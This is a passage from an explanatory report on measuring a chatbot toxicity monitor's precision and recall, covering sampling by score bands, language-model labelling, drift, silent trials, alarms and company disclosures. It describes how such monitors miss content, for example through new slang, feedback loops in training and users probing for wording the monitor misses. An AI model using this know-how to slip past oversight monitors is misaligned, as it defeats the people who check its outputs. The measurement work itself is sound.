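Precision is fairly easy to measure from a random sample of flags. In the earlier sample of 500, 227 were wrong, so the estimated precision is 54.6%, with a 95% interval (the range of values consistent with the sample) of about 50% to 59%. One reviewer could label 500 flags in three days. The operator should sample from all flags, not just the review queue, which contains mostly serious cases.

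Recall is much harder to estimate, because it also depends on the toxic replies the monitor missed. At the high threshold, the monitor misses about 4,000 a day among almost 10 million unflagged replies, or one in 2,500. Suppose people label a random sample of 10,000 unflagged replies, which would take one reviewer 56 working days, and find four toxic ones. Each represents about 1,000 unflagged replies, so the estimate is 4,000 missed a day. But the sample could easily have contained two or eight toxic replies by chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,100 to 10,200 missed a day. If the monitor correctly flags 6,000 a day, its recall could be from 37% to 85%.

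Estimating the number of missed replies to within 20% this way would take about 240,000 labels. The operator can reduce that number by using the classifier's scores to choose which replies to label. In the example, 3,000 of the 4,000 missed replies score between the low and high thresholds, a band that contains only 97,905 replies. The table shows what people might find if they labelled 2,000 replies from that band and 8,000 from below it.

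| | Between the two thresholds | Below the low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged replies | 97,905 | 9,891,100 |
| Replies labelled | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Toxic replies found | 61 | 1 |
| Replies that each one represents | 49 | 1,236 |
| Estimated toxic replies missed | 2,986 | 1,236 |
| 95% interval | 2,300 to 3,800 | 30 to 6,900 |

The operator then has to reweight the results, because it deliberately oversampled the upper band. If band $b$ has $N_b$ replies, and people label $n_b$ of them and find $t_b$ toxic, the estimated number missed is

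$$\hat{M} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{n_b}\,t_b$$

This gives about 4,200. Without reweighting, 62 toxic replies in 10,000 would suggest an absurd 62,000.

With the same number of labels, the estimated range for recall is now about 38% to 68%. The top of the range has fallen a lot but the bottom has hardly moved, because a single toxic reply among 8,000 is weak evidence about the other 9.9 million replies.

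*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends sampling by score bands to estimate recall on social media. If the classifier's scores are poor, toxic replies will be scattered across the bands and the confidence interval will be wide, but reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) reports that sampling by bands reduced the variance of accuracy estimates by over 65% in several cases.

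### Letting a language model do the labelling

To narrow the interval further, the operator needs many more labels from the lower band than people can provide. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses a language model to label content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has measured the prevalence of prohibited content on the site every day for over a year. Labelling takes about a fifteenth of the time that human review took and costs less than a tenth as much.

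Pinterest sets each item's chance of selection individually instead of using fixed bands. The chance rises with the item's views and risk score, plus a small constant so that even the safest-looking item can enter the sample. Most chatbot replies have one reader, so a chatbot operator could leave out the views. The risk score affects only which items Pinterest samples, and the language model labels each item independently of that score, so worse risk scores mainly widen the interval.

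The language model's mistakes matter more. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the violations it reports will be false. Toxicity is even rarer among unflagged replies in the example service, so the same error rate would make about 70% of the model's reports false.

The operator could avoid this by having people check every reply the model flags as toxic. Suppose the model classifies 400,000 replies from the lower band, people confirm 32 of those it flags, and earlier tests suggest that it catches 80% of toxic replies. The operator would then estimate about 990 missed toxic replies a day in that band. Combined with the 2,000 labels from the upper band, this puts recall between roughly 55% and 65%. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, people would check about 4,000 replies from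 the lower band, bringing the total to 6,000 labels instead of 10,000. At GPT-4's earlier price, running the model would cost about $560.

That interval depends on the model catching 80% of the toxic replies in the lower band. If it caught only half, the classifier would be missing about 1,580 a day instead of 990. The model's catch rate may well be lower here than in ordinary tests, since replies that one classifier scores as harmless tend to be difficult for another.

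### When the traffic or the models change

These estimates go out of date as users, language and models change, which engineers call drift. The number of flags can be a misleading sign of drift. In the table, each row after the first changes one thing about the example service at the high threshold.

| | Flags a day | Precision | Toxic replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual traffic | 10,995 | 54.6% | 4,000 |
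| Twice as many toxic replies | 16,990 | 70.6% | 8,000 |
| False positive rate rises to 0.11% | 16,989 | 35.3% | 4,000 |
| 10,000 more toxic replies, all in new slang the classifier misses | 10,990 | 54.6% | 14,000 |

A rise in toxicity and a rise in mistakes can produce the same number of flags. Checking a sample of 500 flags would show which had happened. But in the last row, toxicity has doubled while the number of flags and the precision look normal, so only checking a sample of unflagged replies would reveal the change. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about the takedown counts that social media companies publish, which can rise because there is more hate speech, more enforcement or a new policy.

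Flag rates, scores and successful appeals can still help the operator find the cause of a change.

| Cause | Flag rate | Scores | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New slang | Flat, or falling as people adopt it | More toxic replies in the lower bands | Little change |
| New users | Changes mostly in one language or subject | Shift within that group | May rise in that group |
| New chatbot model | Jumps on release day | Shift across most traffic | May rise weeks later |
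| Retrained classifier | Jumps with no change in traffic | Stored replies get new scores | May rise weeks later |

Appeals are the slowest of these signs, and in the earlier example they overstated the share of wrongful pauses. Still, a sudden rise in appeals from speakers of one language is a good reason to label more of the flags in that language.

When the monitor starts flagging different numbers of replies, the operator can rescore a fixed set of stored replies to check whether the classifier or the traffic has changed. If the scores differ from the original ones, the classifier has changed, and if they match, the difference in flags comes from new text.

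A probe's weights fit only one model, so the operator has to retrain the probe and choose a new threshold before releasing a new chatbot model. If the operator keeps the old probe, it will still return scores, so nothing will appear broken.

A team that has kept the text of its training examples can reuse their labels when it trains a probe for a new model. It can run the text through the new model, record the activations and train the probe on those activations and the existing labels. It should also label some of the new model's replies, because their style and mistakes may differ from the old model's. If the new probe isn't ready in time, a classifier that reads text can cover the gap, though it costs more to run.

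### Fixed versions and a frozen test set

Operators can prevent some unexpected changes in the monitor's behavior by fixing the version of every part of it. The software should also record which classifier, instructions, threshold, policy and chatbot model were in use for each score. Operators need this record to work out later why, for example, the number of flags doubled in a month.

A hosted service may not let the operator stay on one version of the classifier. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective didn't, and Jigsaw announced retraining only in a discussion group that, by its own account, couldn't cover every update. The operator of the example service could send the same 1,000 stored texts to its provider every morning and compare the scores with the previous day's. Tiny differences can come from hardware, but a shift in many scores means the provider has changed something.

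The operator also needs a frozen test set, a collection of labelled replies that it never uses for training. With 2,000 toxic replies in the set, the operator could measure a recall of 60% to within about two percentage points. The harmless half should include hard cases such as translations of abusive messages. Measuring the false positive rate takes far more harmless text, because a rate of 0.05% would produce only one mistake in 2,000 replies.

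A frozen test set gets less useful as language changes. A classifier could keep the same score on it for two years while missing most of the insults people invented in that time. The operator therefore needs the frozen set to detect changes in the classifier, and fresh samples to see how well it handles current traffic.

### Silent trials

Before switching classifiers, the operator can run the new one on live traffic without acting on its scores, as Anthropic did for a month with its cascade for detecting weapons misuse. People then need to label only the replies where the two classifiers disagree.

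Suppose the old and new classifiers both flag the same 8,000 replies a day in the example service. The old one flags another 2,995, and the new one flags a different 2,500. People label 300 replies from each set of extra flags and find that 20% of the old classifier's are correct, compared with 50% of the new one's.

| | Only the old classifier flags | Only the new classifier flags |
|---|---|---|
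| Replies a day | 2,995 | 2,500 |
| Toxic | 599 | 1,250 |
| Harmless | 2,396 | 1,250 |

The new classifier catches about 650 more toxic replies a day, give or take 200, and wrongly flags about 1,150 fewer harmless ones. The operator can learn this from 600 labels without knowing how many toxic replies both classifiers miss.

A silent trial can't show how people will react. When the new classifier interrupts a reply, the user might rephrase, complain or leave, and abusive users will look for wording it misses. The operator should therefore switch over a small share of users first and keep the old classifier ready. In the example service, 1% of users would still provide 100,000 replies a day.

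### Alarms

Some failures need attention within minutes, so the operator should set separate alarms for failed checks and for 99th-percentile latency. The example service sends about 35,000 replies every five minutes, so even a small rise in failures would show quickly. Timed-out checks produce no flags, so the operator should calculate the flag rate by dividing flags by completed checks.

A check can also finish on time but return a meaningless result, for example if a software update cuts off the text before the classifier reads it. To catch this, the software can send a known toxic text through the live system every minute and raise an alarm if no flag appears. It should exclude these test texts from the statistics.

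Staff would learn to ignore alarms that went off too often. An operator that checks 20 rates daily and raises an alarm whenever one leaves its 95% range would get about one false alarm a day. Pinterest alerts staff only when a weekly change in prevalence exceeds the smallest change its sample can reliably detect. Before accepting that prevalence has changed, staff have the language model relabel the same items, and they send the items that most affect the estimate to experts.

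### The feedback loop in training

If operators retrain the classifier only on flags that people have reviewed, it never learns from the toxic replies it missed. Operators want to use these flags because they are already labeled.

Suppose users start asking for insults in new slang and the classifier scores the replies at 0.1, too low to flag. Nobody reviews those replies, so none of them are labeled toxic in the next training set. If the operator treats all unflagged replies as harmless examples, it trains the classifier to ignore the slang. Meanwhile, reviewers' corrections teach the classifier to avoid false flags. Precision rises and flags fall, so the monitor appears to be improving even though its recall is getting worse.

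The samples used to measure recall can break this loop. Labelling 2,000 replies a day from just below the high threshold would give the example service about 1,800 missed toxic replies a month. The service could train the classifier on most of these and keep the rest for testing. Toxic replies with very low scores would still be rare in that collection, so the operator should add abuse reported by users or found by a different kind of classifier.

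The monitor's actions also affect the training data. If the monitor stops a reply at the first insult, nobody sees how it would have continued. A classifier trained on those fragments might learn that toxic replies are short. The operator could record where each reply stopped and train on harmless replies cut to similar lengths.

### What companies publish

People outside the company can't draw these samples, so they mostly depend on what it publishes. The Digital Services Act requires the services it covers to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. Taken literally, accuracy is the share of correct decisions, which is almost useless as a measure when toxic replies are rare. The example service would be 99.91% accurate at the high threshold, 99.90% if it flagged nothing and 98.99% at the low threshold.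 Wei and colleagues argue that the term should mean precision and recall, which reflect the law's concern for both free expression and protection from discrimination.

Facebook, YouTube and Snap publish prevalence figures, and Wei and colleagues note that recall can be calculated from these and the number of violations a company acted on. But an outsider would also need to know how many of those actions were correct, because counting incorrect ones inflates recall. For the example service, dividing all 10,995 flags by the 10,000 toxic replies gives an impossible recall of 110%.

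OpenAI (2026) made a fuller disclosure in November 2026, when it published a model card, a document on how a model works and how well it performs, for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated from an evaluation on user-uploaded images that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Each flag was therefore about twice as likely to be right. Having fewer false flags would save reviewers a great deal of work and spare many innocent users from having their images flagged.

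The comparison has limits even for images. Precision could have doubled from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, and knowing that the new tool finds as many abusive images as the old one doesn't tell us how many both miss. Early partners' results also varied with what they measured. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while invideo AI, a video-making service, reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

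ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says the classifier's card explains why precision can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic. ROOST, which builds free safety tools and helps distribute the classifier, also reports that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video and wants shared, independent benchmarks.

The card also gives results by age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. They can't tell whether competing classifiers do better, because other developers don't publish such cards. (Two of the article's authors have ties to ROOST.)

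None of these percentages carry over to toxic text, but the operator of a toxicity monitor could publish the same kinds of results. Readers would need precision and recall on live traffic for each language and category, with uncertainty intervals, the threshold and the date of the sample. Publishing the error rates would do little to help people evade the monitor, though the exact threshold might help a few.

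OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention, with the first edition due in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). The share of warnings and police referrals that later proved justified would be more informative than the number issued. A report on violence may also contain little about insults and harassment.

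### What outside testers can find

Outsiders can also test the chatbot directly. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, has tested ChatGPT as a teenager would use it. Such tests can reveal individual conversations in which a promised safeguard failed, even if a company's averages might hide those failures.

Test conversations are much less suited to measuring how often failures happen than to finding them. If one ordinary reply in 1,000 is toxic, a tester who sends 500 ordinary messages has a 61% chance of seeing no toxic replies. Testers therefore use provocative messages, which produce more failures but don't show how often an ordinary user would see one.

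A tester also sees only what reaches the screen. If the chatbot insults them, they can't tell whether the classifier missed the insult or flagged it in the background after they had read it. If the chatbot refuses a harmless request, the refusal might come from the monitor or from the chatbot's own training. The auditors who sent five million queries to commercial moderation services could measure bias because those services return scores, which a chatbot's users never see.

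Testers can still compare outcomes by sending the same harmless request in two dialects, or with one group's name replaced by another's, and counting how often the chatbot refuses or stops. Measuring precision and recall, however, requires the operator to let independent auditors draw and label their own random samples of flagged and unflagged replies. More people would then see private conversations, so the operator should first remove names and contact details and show the auditors only the replies and context they need.
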